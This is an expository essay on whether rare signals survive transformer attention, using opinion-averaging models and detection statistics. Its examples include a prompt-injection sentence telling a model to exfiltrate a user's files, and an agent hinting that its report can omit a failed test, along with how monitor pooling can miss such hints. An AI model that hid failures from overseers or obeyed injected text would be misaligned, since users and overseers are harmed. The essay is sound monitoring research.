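# Attention as repeated averaging, and whether rare signals survive it

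## How attention averages tokens, and what it means for a rare signal to survive

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from other tokens, so by the last layer a token's vector reflects much of the text around it.

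Statisticians and economists have studied repeated averaging since the 1970s as a model of how people in a group influence each other. When people keep replacing their opinions with averages of other people's, their opinions usually converge, and something that only one person knew can end up with very little influence. Attention resembles this process, which raises the question of whether a minority signal, meaning information carried by one or a few tokens out of many, survives through a language model's layers.

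Suppose a user asks a language model to summarize a 10,000-token document, and someone else has planted a 20-token sentence in it that tells the model to send the user's files to an outside address. The planted sentence is an injected instruction, meaning a command that a third party places in material the model reads for its task. The user would be happy for it to get lost. Or suppose an AI agent has worked on a task for hours, and one sentence in its long transcript hints at deception, perhaps a passing remark that the final report need not mention a failed test. The people who run a monitor on the transcript want it to catch that sentence.

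Both signals are a tiny share of their texts, but they may not be equally hard to keep. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect a difference. A popular test of long-text recall hides one artificial sentence, which announces a "special magic number", in a long text and then asks for the number. So-called linear models, which replace attention with a cheaper running summary, look nearly flawless on it. On a harder test named BabiLong the best of them scores 44.8, against 55.3 for an attention-based model of the same size. The paper's explanation is that the artificial sentence stands out from its surroundings, which gives a model a strong cue to keep it, while ordinary information such as a birth year blends in. A crude injected instruction is probably more like the magic number, and the hint of deception more like the birth year. (An attacker can of course write an instruction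 that blends in.)

### The parts of a transformer

Before the first layer, the network looks up a starting vector for each token. Information about the token's position enters either here or inside attention.

Attention multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Token i's score for token j is the inner product of i's query with j's key, divided by a constant. The score is high when the query and key are long and point the same way. Softmax then turns token i's scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Token i receives the average of all the values under these weights. *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (Altafini, 2026) describes the same step as a convex combination (a weighted average) of the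 tokens, followed by multiplication with the value matrix.

A layer runs several of these mechanisms, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and an output matrix combines their results. A skip connection then adds the layer's input to its output, so each token's new vector still includes its earlier one. Next, a feed-forward layer, which is a small two-step network, processes each token's vector separately, so no information passes between tokens there. It has its own skip connection, and normalization steps keep the vectors from growing too large.

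Models that generate text also use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector at any position therefore depends only on the text up to that position, a fact that *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) relies on. If the injected instruction starts at token 6,000, the vectors of the first 5,999 tokens contain no trace of it at any layer. To produce output, the network uses the last token's vector to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities with another softmax. It picks a next token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

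### One head, worked by hand

In matrix form a head is short. Following Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, and leaving out a constant term, one can write it as

$$X' = PXW.$$

Here X has one row per token, P contains the attention weights, and W merges the value and output matrices. P is row-stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and every row sums to 1, so each row of PX is a weighted average of the rows of X.

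Take three tokens with two-number vectors, where the second number stands for a minority signal that only token 2 carries. Let token 3 have scores of 0, 0 and 0.69 for tokens 1, 2 and 3. Raising e to those powers gives 1, 1 and 2, which sum to 4, so the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Let token 2 split its attention evenly between token 1 and itself. Token 1 has nothing before it and must give itself a weight of 1. If W leaves vectors unchanged, then

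$$PX=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0.25&0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&0.5\\0.75&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last row is 0.25 × (1, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0.75, 0.25). The signal had strength 1 at token 2 and 0 elsewhere. Now it has strength 0.5 at token 2 and 0.25 at token 3, and the mask has prevented it from reaching token 1. Another round with the same P would reduce its strength at token 2 to 0.25.

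The skip connection slows this down. It turns PX into X + PX, which is twice (I + P)X/2, where I is the identity matrix. The rows of (I + P)/2 also sum to 1, so when W = I, a head with a skip connection still averages the tokens, but with extra weight on each token's own vector. Normalization removes the factor of 2, although it rescales each token by a slightly different amount. In the example, token 2 keeps 0.75 of its signal after one round and about 0.56 after two.

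### Tokens as people

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the standard model of opinion averaging in 1974. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) presents it as a process in which each member of a group adopts, in each period, a weighted average of the previous period's opinions, possibly including their own. The weights form a row-stochastic matrix. *Economic Networks* (2022) calls this the trust matrix, because the entry in row i and column j is how much person i trusts person j's opinion. The rounds continue until the group reaches consensus, meaning that everyone holds the same opinion.

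Attention translates directly into a discussion in which people average their opinions. A token is a person, its vector is an opinion, attention weights are trust, and a layer is one round. The causal mask makes the first token of every text attend only to itself, like the person in *Economic Networks* who trusts only his own opinion. The algebra also carries over to many rounds. Dong and colleagues use the fact that a product of row-stochastic matrices is row-stochastic, so any number of pure averaging steps can only produce averages of the starting vectors.

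Lu and colleagues described tokens as interacting particles in 2019. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, credit that work as, to their knowledge, the earliest of its kind, and they made the link to opinion dynamics explicit. The closest model they found was Krause's, which is later than DeGroot's and has people give more weight to those whose opinions are near their own. Working from the opinion-dynamics side, Gianfelice and Scola (2026) write in *The consensus problem for opinion dynamics with local average random interactions* that the equations of a transformer are precisely those of a consensus model such as Krause's.

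"Precisely" is too strong. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) also treats attention as a consensus process, but notes two differences from most consensus models in control theory: the weights depend on the tokens, and a matrix transforms what the tokens pass on. Krause's model also has weights that depend on content, but it has no such matrix. Its weights come from the distance between opinions, whereas learned queries and keys can direct attention to a token that is nothing like the one attending.

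### Where the comparison breaks down

Content-dependent weights can help a rare signal survive averaging. In DeGroot's model, trust is fixed in advance, so a member's opinion gets the same weight however important it is. In attention, the weights depend on the text. Raising token 2's score in the example from 0 to 3 increases its weight in token 3's average from 0.25 to 0.87. Training can produce heads that give high scores to commands, names or numbers, and a head that does this for commands gives an injected instruction more weight than an equal average over 10,000 tokens would.

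The weights also change from layer to layer, because the vectors have changed and because each layer usually has its own query and key matrices. Some language models, such as ALBERT, instead share one set of matrices across all layers, and Altafini uses ALBERT to test a theory that assumes this sharing. The same paper lists what mathematical work on attention typically leaves out: position, the feed-forward layers, the causal mask, and all heads but one. A theorem about that simplified system has to be checked separately before anyone applies it to a working model.

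Value and output matrices take attention further from simple averaging. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (Zhang and Papyan, 2026) describes a head as averaging projected token vectors. Suppose W in the three-token example multiplies the second number by 4. Token 3 then receives (0.75, 1), so the signal arrives as strong as it started, which no trust matrix could produce. If W multiplies the second number by 0 instead, token 3 receives (0.75, 0), and none of the signal gets through, even though token 2 had a quarter of the attention. An attention weight alone therefore does not determine how much of a signal a token passes on.

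Parallel heads complicate this further. One head can carry the signal when the others in its layer don't, and because each head has its own W, the sum of their outputs is generally not an average. To handle this, Dong and colleagues write the output of an attention-only network as a sum over paths. Each path goes through one head, or the skip connection, at every layer, and has its own row-stochastic matrix and its own W. A network with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13¹² paths, or about 23 trillion. Only one of them skips every layer, and it leaves the token's starting vector unchanged.

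Feed-forward layers have no counterpart in the opinion model. They are nonlinear, so they can erase a faint component, or amplify it once it passes some threshold.

Finally, the classical results describe what happens as the number of rounds goes to infinity, but a language model has only some dozens of layers. To study the long run in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, researchers had to feed the vectors from its final layer back into its first. In deep stacks of pure attention, all token vectors converge towards a common one, which is called rank collapse, but how much of it occurs in a real model at its normal depth has to be measured.

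### Four senses of survival

A signal can "survive" in at least four senses. It may still be *present* in the vector of the token that carried it. It may be *readable* at the last token, from which the model computes the next word. It may have an *effect*, meaning the model's output would have been different without it. And it may be *detectable* by a given monitor.

Presence is the easiest to satisfy, since the skip connections keep adding a token's earlier vector back in. But it can hold while readability fails. In the three-token example, with the skip connection and the W that multiplies the second number by 0, token 2 ends up at (0.5, 1) and token 3 at (1.75, 0). Token 2 still has the signal at full strength, but none of it has reached the last token.

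In a real model, an exact zero of this kind practically never occurs. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. The proof relies on the network being a smooth function of its parameters. For any two prompts, the difference between the final vectors is either zero for all parameter settings or zero only on a set of measure zero, and a single setting with a nonzero difference rules out the first case. For prompts that differ somewhere before the end, they construct such a setting by letting one head attend almost entirely to the place where the prompts diverge. Training by gradient descent does not lead into the measure-zero set, and in billions of comparisons on six models they found no two prompts with the same final vector.

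So the 10,000-token document leaves different traces at the last token with and without the injected instruction, but the theorem puts no lower limit on the size of the difference. The algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built to reconstruct a prompt also needs the vectors at every position. Recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method for it to future work. A more practical standard for "readable" is that a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, can recover the signal from the last token of texts outside the probe's training data. If any trace were enough, nearly every signal would count as readable.

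Even by that standard, a readable signal may have no effect. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) uses prompts that assign tasks to several named entities, add distracting text, and then ask for one entity's task. When gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered wrongly, a probe at the last position still found the right answer 73% of the time. Guessing among the tasks in the prompt would succeed about once in six or eight tries.

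A wrong answer doesn't show that a model lost information it held earlier, as Ravulapalli and Chadha demonstrate with a small counterexample. In it, a model chooses between two answers. Its score for answer A is always 0, and its score for answer B is −1 when the signal is present and −2 when it is absent. The model always picks the higher score, A, even though the score for B reveals whether the signal was present. (If the model instead samples its answer, the probability of B is 27% with the signal and 12% without it, so whether the signal affects the output depends on how the answer is chosen.) They also pushed the vectors at one layer of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, towards the probe's answer. This corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for an equally large push in a random direction. The later layers can evidently respond to the information when it is strong enough, but this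 doesn't prove that they use it in normal operation.

The next word depends only on the last token's vector, so a signal that changes the output must have left a trace there, even if a particular probe can't detect it. With each word the model writes, a new last token can attend to all the earlier text, so an injected instruction that didn't affect the first word of a summary can still affect the second.

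Whether a signal is detectable depends on the monitor as much as on the model. Suppose a probe gives each of the 20 tokens in the deceptive sentence a score of 5 and the other 9,980 tokens of a transcript a score of 0. A monitor that averages over all tokens gets 0.01, which is below any sensible threshold, while one that takes the maximum gets 5, even though the vectors are the same. A monitor can also detect a signal that has no effect on the output, such as an injected instruction that the model goes on to ignore.

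## When repeated averaging ends in agreement, and who decides the result

The social psychologist John R. P. French published a version of the averaging model in 1956, before DeGroot's 1974 paper. In French's version, averaging follows from a balance of forces. The mathematician Frank Harary quotes French's postulates in a chapter of Cartwright's 1959 collection *Studies in Social Power*. Under these postulates, anyone who tries to influence a person pulls on that person's opinion with a force proportional to the influencer's power and to the distance between the two opinions. The person's own opinion pulls back, and within one unit of time the person moves to the point where the pulls cancel. Suppose the person starts with opinion a, which pulls with strength r, and one influencer with opinion b has power p. The new opinion x satisfies r(a − x) + p(b − x) = 0, so x = (ra + pb)/(r + p), which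 is a weighted average of a and b.

For a whole group, the rule is

$$x(t+1)=W\,x(t),$$

where x(t) lists everyone's opinions after t rounds and W is the fixed trust matrix. French's main theorems cover the case where a person gives equal weight to everyone they listen to. DeGroot and Keith Lehrer later proposed the version with arbitrary weights, independently of French, as a way for experts to reach rational agreement, according to Proskurnikov, Calafiore and Cao (2019), in *Recurrent Averaging Inequalities in Multi-Agent Control and Social Dynamics Modeling*. Since every round multiplies by W again, x(t) = Wᵗx(0), and the outcome depends on what the high powers of W look like.

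### When a group reaches consensus

Influence in a group can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from A to B whenever B gives weight to A's opinion. Proskurnikov and colleagues state that the group reaches consensus from every possible set of initial opinions if and only if two conditions hold. At least one member must be able to reach everyone else by following arrows, and the lengths of the closed loops among all such members must have no common divisor greater than 1, a property called aperiodicity.

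If a group has two factions that listen only to themselves, it is not connected, and each faction keeps its own opinion. Two people who each adopt the other's opinion are connected but not aperiodic, because every loop between them has an even length. If they start at 0 and 1, they swap opinions forever. If one of them also gives some weight to their own opinion, their opinions converge, because this creates a loop of length 1.

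Attention meets both conditions. Softmax gives every token a positive weight on itself, and the causal mask lets the first token reach every later one. If a stack of layers only applied the same attention weights repeatedly, its tokens would converge to the same value.

### One signal among three members

Consider a group with the trust matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.1&0.1\\0.2&0.6&0.2\\0.2&0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

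and let only the third member hold a signal, so that the opinions start at (0, 0, 1). One round gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.6), and a second gives (0.16, 0.26, 0.42). After ten rounds all three opinions are within 0.002 of 0.25, which is the limit.

The number 0.25 is the third member's influence weight, meaning the share of that member's starting opinion in the consensus. The influence weights are the ones that give a weighted sum of the opinions that no round of averaging changes. If π is the row of weights, the sum is πx before a round and πWx after it, so it stays the same for every x when πW = π. This makes π a left eigenvector of W with eigenvalue 1. Here π = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). (For the first column, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5.) The sum starts at 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 and stays there. Because the weights add up to 1, the sum equals the common opinion once everyone agrees, so that opinion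 is 0.25.

A member is influential if influential members give them weight. Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, point out that the same vector is known as PageRank when the members are web pages. By their formula, if listening is mutual and everyone gives equal weight to all the opinions they hear, including their own, a member's influence is proportional to the number of opinions they hear. Someone with nine contacts therefore has five times the influence of someone with one. Harary proved that a connected group ends at the plain average of its starting opinions only if the columns of W sum to 1 as well as the rows. The example doesn't meet this condition, since its columns sum to 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9.

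The other eigenvalues of W, 0.6 and 0.4, determine how fast the members approach agreement. Each belongs to a pattern of disagreement. The difference between the first member's opinion and the average of the other two shrinks to 0.6 of its size each round, and the difference between the second and third members' opinions shrinks to 0.4 of its size. The second-largest eigenvalue, 0.6, determines the long-run speed. Starting from (0, 0, 1), the gap between the highest and lowest opinions falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.26 and 0.14, and it never keeps more than 60% of its size from one round to the next.

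At a rate of 0.6, disagreement falls to about a hundredth of its starting value in nine rounds. At 0.99 it would take 459 rounds, many more than a typical language model has layers. Bullo, Fagnani and Franci (2019) note in *Finite-Time Influence Systems and the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* that the time to approximate consensus typically grows without limit as groups get larger, so they study what the model does in a fixed number of rounds. In the example, the third member's signal contributes 0.33 to the group's average opinion at the start, 0.30 after one round and 0.28 after two, and its contribution approaches the influence weight of 0.25 as the rounds continue.

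Averaging has weakened the signal here without erasing it, but we can no longer tell from the result which member started with it. The group would also have ended at 0.25 if the second member had started at 1 and the others at 0, or if everyone had started at 0.25. A monitor with only the consensus therefore could not distinguish one strongly deceptive sentence from a slightly suspicious tone throughout the transcript, and it could not locate the sentence.

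Because this W is invertible, the exact opinions after any finite number of rounds still determine the starting ones. Similarly, the final vectors of a language model almost surely differ between any two prompts. But after ten rounds, whether the second or the third member held the signal changes the opinions by only 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001.

Some members lose their signal completely. In an example that Harary reproduces from French, A listens to nobody, B and C each average their own opinion with A's, and D averages their own with B's and C's. D never hears A directly, yet A's share of D's opinion rises from 0 after one round to 1/3 after two and 11/18 after three, and approaches 1. The influence weights are 1 for A and 0 for everyone else. Harary writes in his chapter of Cartwright's volume that the starting opinions of members outside the controlling group have "absolutely no effect" on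 the final one. Under a causal mask the first token is in A's position, so with pure averaging and unlimited layers, an injected instruction in the middle of a document would have an influence weight of 0.

### When the weights change every round

Attention weights differ from layer to layer, so a closer model is x(t+1) = W(t)x(t), with a new matrix in each round. The outcome depends on the product W(t)···W(1)W(0).

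A group that switches between matrices may never reach consensus, even if each matrix would produce it on its own. For example, three people with opinions a, b and c might alternate between two rules. Under rule 1, the second person copies the first, the third copies the second, and the first changes nothing. Under rule 2, the first copies the second, the second copies the third, and the third changes nothing. Either rule alone produces consensus in two rounds. But if the group alternates them, starting with rule 1, the opinions become (a, a, b), then (a, b, b), then (a, a, b) again, and so on forever.

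The statistician Jacob Wolfowitz found a condition in 1963 that excludes such cases. If all the matrices come from a finite list, and repeating any product of them, however long, leads to consensus, then every infinite sequence from the list also leads to consensus. The alternating rules fail this test because their product, one full cycle, keeps a and b apart.

Proskurnikov and colleagues give a condition that is easier to check. Everyone must always give some weight to their own opinion, and every nonzero weight must be at least some fixed positive minimum. There must also be a number T such that the combined arrows from any T consecutive rounds contain paths from at least one member to all the others. As of 2019, they knew of no condition that was both necessary and sufficient.

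For attention, the minimum is the doubtful part. Softmax weights are never zero, but they can be extremely small. Consider two people at 0 and 1 who give each other a weight of 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. The gap between them shrinks by factors of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, whose product is about 0.29. They listen to each other in every round and never agree. (In bounded-confidence models, where people ignore opinions too far from their own, weights can fall to zero and the group can split into clusters.)

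If the group reaches consensus under changing weights, the result is still a weighted average of the starting opinions, but the influence weights depend on the whole sequence of matrices. The left eigenvector is replaced by a sequence of rows of weights π(t), one for each round, linked by π(t) = π(t+1)W(t). A member's weight in π(t) is how much their opinion at round t counts toward the final result. *A Perron-Frobenius Theorem for Strongly Aperiodic Stochastic Chains* (2022) studies these sequences, which go back to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov.

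The order of the rounds now matters. If the three-member example begins with a special round in which everyone gives the third member a weight of 0.8, all three opinions become 0.8 and stay there. If that round comes after ten ordinary rounds, all three opinions are already near 0.25, and it changes almost nothing. So in a model that only averages, a head that picks out a rare token has to do so early, while that token's vector still differs from the others. And since attention weights depend on the text, nobody can calculate a token's influence weight without running the model on that text.

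### Members who stay tied to their first opinion

Real groups often keep disagreeing even though everyone listens to everyone. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, developed a model that allows for this by letting the conditions that formed people's first opinions continue to act on them. Its simplest form is in Friedkin and Johnsen (1997), *Social positions in influence networks*. With k for the strength of social influence, it is

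$$x(t+1)=k\,W\,x(t)+(1-k)\,x(0).$$

In every round, each person gives weight 1 − k to their starting opinion. At k = 1 this is DeGroot's model. For smaller k, setting x(t+1) = x(t) and solving shows that opinions stop changing at (1 − k)(I − kW)⁻¹x(0). The 1990 paper proves that these final opinions approach the DeGroot consensus as k approaches 1, provided the powers of W converge to a matrix that gives everyone the same opinion.

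If everyone gives the same weight to all members, WX is the group mean, which never changes. Each member ends at (1 − k) times their own start plus k times the mean. If one of 10,000 members starts at 1, the rest start at 0, and k = 0.9, that member ends at about 0.1 and everyone else at 0.00009. The tie to starting values preserves part of that member's signal where it began, but makes it slightly weaker everywhere else, at 0.00009 instead of 0.0001.

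In the three-member example with k = 0.5, the opinions end at about 0.07, 0.12 and 0.74, instead of all settling at 0.25. Anyone who sees these final opinions can also tell who held the signal.

Attachment to first opinions can also create disagreement. Friedkin and Johnsen give the example of eight people in two cliques of four, with leaders who start at 0 and 100. One person in each clique listens to the other clique, and these two both start at 50. With k = 0.75 they end at 32.5 and 67.5, because each moves towards their own leader. They end up together near 50 only when k is close to 1. *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* (2017) extends the model to weights that change over time, and attachment to first opinions can prevent consensus there too.

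Giving more weight to one's own current value is a weaker protection than this. In its simplest form, (I + W)/2, a skip connection averages the attention output with the token's previous vector, not its first one. In the three-member example, this raises the second-largest eigenvalue from 0.6 to 0.8, so consensus takes about twice as long, but the influence weights are still 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

### A member who never changes

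If the third member ignores everybody else, the third row of W becomes (0, 0, 1) and the other two rows stay the same. The table lists the opinions of the first, second and third members under both versions of W.

| Round | Third member averages | Third member never changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.20, 1 |
| 2 | 0.16, 0.26, 0.42 | 0.20, 0.34, 1 |
| 5 | 0.23, 0.26, 0.27 | 0.46, 0.59, 1 |
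| 10 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.72, 0.80, 1 |
| Limit | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 1, 1 |

The influence weights are now (0, 0, 1). In *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks*, Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021) call a member who listens only to itself a bot, and prove that a single bot brings every member of a finite connected group to its own opinion. This can be explained with a random walk in which a walker moves at each step from a person to someone that person listens to, with the trust weights as probabilities. Mossel and Tamuz treat a person's opinion after t rounds as the expected starting opinion of whoever the walker reaches after t steps, starting from that person. In a connected group, every walker eventually reaches the bot and then never leaves, because the bot listens only to itself.

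Under the same averaging rule, a minority view can therefore either disappear or take over the group, depending on whether the person who holds it listens to the others. If two bots disagree, the group never reaches consensus. In the example, if the first member stays at 0 and the third at 1, the second settles at 0.5.

Takeover can be very slow, though. Suppose one token stays fixed at 1, while 9,999 others start at 0 and spread their attention evenly over all 10,000 tokens in each round. After 50 rounds the others have reached only 0.005, and they take about 6,900 rounds to reach 0.5. If each of them instead gives the fixed token 10% of its attention, they reach 0.99 within 50 rounds. At the depth of a real language model, an unchanging token would therefore need a substantial share of attention to take over.

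A member who keeps listening can also move the group without limit. Suppose the third member averages as before but adds 0.01 to the result each time. That member has an influence weight of 0.25, so the group's weighted sum of opinions rises by 0.0025 every round. Amir and colleagues show that a tiny distortion in how one person perceives others' opinions can move the group to any other opinion.

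They propose a small change to the averaging rule that limits such damage. They first called it ε-DeGroot, and the published version is Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2025), *Granular DeGroot dynamics*. Each person compares their own opinion with the average of their neighbors' opinions. If the two are within a tolerance ε of each other, the person changes nothing. Otherwise the person moves just far enough to be exactly ε away from that average. (For technical reasons, the opinion that the person compares is the one from two rounds earlier.)

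In a row of people who each listen to the people next to them, a bot at one end is fixed at 1 and everyone else starts at 0. Under ordinary averaging, the whole row ends at 1. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the bot's neighbor stops at about 0.47 and the next person at 0.13. The neighbors of the person after that average 0.07, which is within the tolerance, so that person stays at 0, as does everyone further along.

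Amir and colleagues' general theorem covers groups in which everyone starts with an independent, noisy estimate of the same true value. Golub and Jackson had shown that ordinary averaging brings large groups close to the truth if no member is too influential. With a small enough ε, the modified rule also brings a person close to the truth with high probability if no bot is within a certain number of steps of that person. The theorem requires a limit on how many neighbors anyone has and on how fast the number of people within r steps grows with r. A street grid qualifies because that number grows roughly like r², but a network that keeps branching like a family tree does not.

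The tolerance ε that blocks a bot's influence also blocks a faint but genuine signal. If a person at 0 has 20 neighbors, one at 1 and the rest at 0, the neighbors' average is 0.05, so with ε = 0.1 the person doesn't move. If the neighbor at 1 is surrounded only by people at 0, that neighbor drops to 0.1 in a single update.

Ordinary attention has no such tolerance, and adding one would not make the theorem's guarantee apply. With full causal attention, every token after an injected instruction can attend to it directly, however long the document is, so being far from the instruction does not protect a token from it.

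## Why a wise crowd can lose what one member knows

A group that reaches consensus by averaging may agree on something true or something false. Suppose each member starts with an estimate of the same quantity, such as the weight of an ox. If the errors in these estimates are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the mean of n estimates has variance σ²/n, so its typical error is σ/√n. If 10,000 people are each typically off by 50 kg, their mean is typically off by 0.5 kg.

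Real errors often don't have mean zero. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked students in Zurich for the population density of Switzerland, which was 184 people per square kilometer. The mean of the first guesses was 2,644. Some guesses were far too high, and no guess could be equally far below the truth without being negative. The geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the guesses, was 132. Across all six questions, the mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21.3% of cases, compared with 77.1% on the logarithmic scale.

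Errors may also be correlated. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2019), in *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment*, give the example of many news outlets that combine their own research with a report from one common source. If every outlet gives the source a weight of 0.5 and the source is off by 10, the average over all outlets is off by about 5, however many there are. If half the outlets instead give the source a weight of 0.2 and the rest still give it 0.5, the two groups' averages are off by 2 and 5, and a reader who knows the weights can solve for the truth. A plain average over all the outlets would still be off by 3.5.

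### Golub and Jackson's theorem

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when repeated averaging keeps the benefit of large numbers. They consider a sequence of ever larger groups, each with a fixed trust matrix under which opinions converge. The starting opinions in each group are independent and lie between 0 and 1. Their mean is the true value μ, and their variances never fall below some positive number. The sequence is *wise* if the largest distance between any member's final opinion and μ goes to zero in probability as the groups grow. The theorem is that

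$$\text{the sequence is wise if and only if } \pi_{\max}(n)\to 0,$$

where π_max(n) is the largest influence weight in the group of size n.

The proof is short for groups that reach consensus. The consensus is the average of the starting opinions, weighted by influence, so its variance is the sum of πᵢ²σᵢ². An opinion between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, and the influence weights sum to 1, so the total is at most π_max/4. If π_max goes to zero, the variance does too. Conversely, the variance is at least π_max² times the smallest individual variance, so it can't vanish while one member keeps a fixed share of the influence.

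In the simplest wise sequence, everyone gives everyone equal weight, so each influence weight is 1/n. A sequence isn't wise if each follower gives a leader's opinion a weight of 0.1 and their own 0.9, while the leader keeps 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 equally among the followers. By Golub and Jackson's formula, the leader's influence weight is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1/6 at every group size, so the typical error of the consensus never falls below a sixth of the leader's own.

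Influence can also build up indirectly. In another of their examples, people stand in a line and listen only to their neighbors. Suppose each person gives a weight of 0.9 to the person in front and 0.1 to the person behind, and the first person, who has no one in front, gives the 0.9 to their own opinion. In a long line, the first person has an influence weight of about 0.89, although only one other person listens to them directly.

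These results are about endless rounds of averaging. For a fixed number of rounds, Bullo and colleagues show that a large group's average opinion stays accurate if and only if the largest share that any one starting opinion has in that average goes to zero as the group grows. A group can meet Golub and Jackson's condition without meeting this one. For example, if 5,000 people copy member 1 while member 1 and 4,999 others average equally among themselves, member 1's starting opinion makes up about half of the group's average after one round. After two rounds, the copiers have adopted member 1's new opinion, which is the mean of the 5,000 averaging members' starting opinions, and the share has dropped to 1 in 5,000.

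### One informed member among many

Suppose one member starts at m because they know something, and everyone else starts at 0 because they don't. The consensus is m times that member's influence weight, so it is at most m × π_max(n), which goes to zero in a wise sequence. The condition that removes each individual's error also removes each individual's private knowledge, because averaging treats both the same way.

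This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that everyone has a noisy but unbiased estimate. Golub and Jackson put a lower limit on the variances so that a few extremely well-informed members can't account for the group's success, and they acknowledge that paying heavy attention to a small group may be good if its members know much more than the rest. Mossel and Tamuz show that, for yes-or-no questions, equal influence gives the best chance of a correct consensus when everyone's information is independent and equally good. If one member knows the answer and the others are guessing, it is best to give that member all the influence, a weight of 1. No fixed set of weights is best in both situations, so choosing the best weights requires knowing whether one member is informed and, if so, which one.

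The loss also depends on treating ignorance as an opinion of 0. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2019) studies a version of DeGroot's model in which people without information stay out of the average until they hear from someone who has some. If only one person is informed, that person's opinion spreads through the group at full strength. If several are informed, each one's influence is roughly proportional to how many others first hear of the matter through them, and in one of the paper's example networks the group's final opinion reflects essentially one person's signal. Attention can't leave tokens out in this way, but a head that gives uninformative tokens very low scores has nearly the same effect.

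### The mean and the maximum

The contrast between spread-out and concentrated information is easiest to see with scores. Let n scores be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and add m to one of them. The mean of all the scores rises by m/n. Its standard error is 1/√n, so in standard errors the rise is

$$\frac{m/n}{1/\sqrt n}=\frac{m}{\sqrt n}.$$

For n = 10,000 and m = 6, this is 0.06 standard errors, which nobody could distinguish from chance.

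Unlike the mean, the maximum of 10,000 scores usually shows clearly when one of them has been raised by 6. The chance that an ordinary score exceeds a level t is roughly e raised to the power −t²/2 (the exact value is somewhat smaller). Among n scores, the expected number above t is about n times that chance, which equals 1 when t = √(2 ln n). Ordinary scores therefore rarely go much above √(2 ln n), which is about 4.3 for n = 10,000. A text 100 times as long would raise this level only to about 5.3, but it would shrink the rise in the mean to 0.006 standard errors.

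Suppose instead that the signal adds 0.06 to each of the 10,000 scores. Someone who knew in advance which scores would rise, and by how much, could detect this signal as easily as the lone score of 6, since each would stand out by 6 standard errors. Without that knowledge, the mean misses the lone score and the maximum misses the small increase across all scores. The table gives the probability of an alarm when the maximum's threshold is 4.3 and the mean's threshold is set to give the same false alarm rate.

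| Signal | Alarm from the mean | Alarm from the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% |
| One score raised by 6 | 9% | 96% |
| Every score raised by 0.06 | almost 100% | 11% |

The maximum also picks up any stray high score. The false-alarm rate of 8% assumes normally distributed noise, and real scores often have more extreme values. If one harmless token in 10,000 scores above 6, perhaps because a character in a novel lies to a friend, then about 63% of harmless texts of this length set off the alarm. A single stray score would hardly move the mean. This choice arises in language-model monitors when they combine per-token scores into one, a step called pooling.

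Many signals affect more than one score but not all of them. The best-known paper in the statistical theory of such signals is *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* by David Donoho and Jiashun Jin (2004). Their test counts the scores above each of many thresholds and finds the threshold where the count is the most standard deviations above what noise alone would produce. If 60 out of 10,000 scores are each raised by 2, the mean rises by only 1.2 standard errors, and the highest score passes 4.3 only about half the time. But about 23 scores exceed 3, compared with 13.5 from noise alone, an excess of about 2.6 standard deviations.

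In the limit of large n, the maximum is as good as any test when fewer than about n^(1/4) scores carry the signal, which is 10 out of 10,000. When between 10 and 100 (√n) scores carry it, Donoho and Jin's test can detect signals that the maximum misses. According to the theory, some signals are too faint for any test to detect, such as a lone score that rises by 2 among 10,000, unless there is other information about where to look.

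### Facts that only one person in a group has

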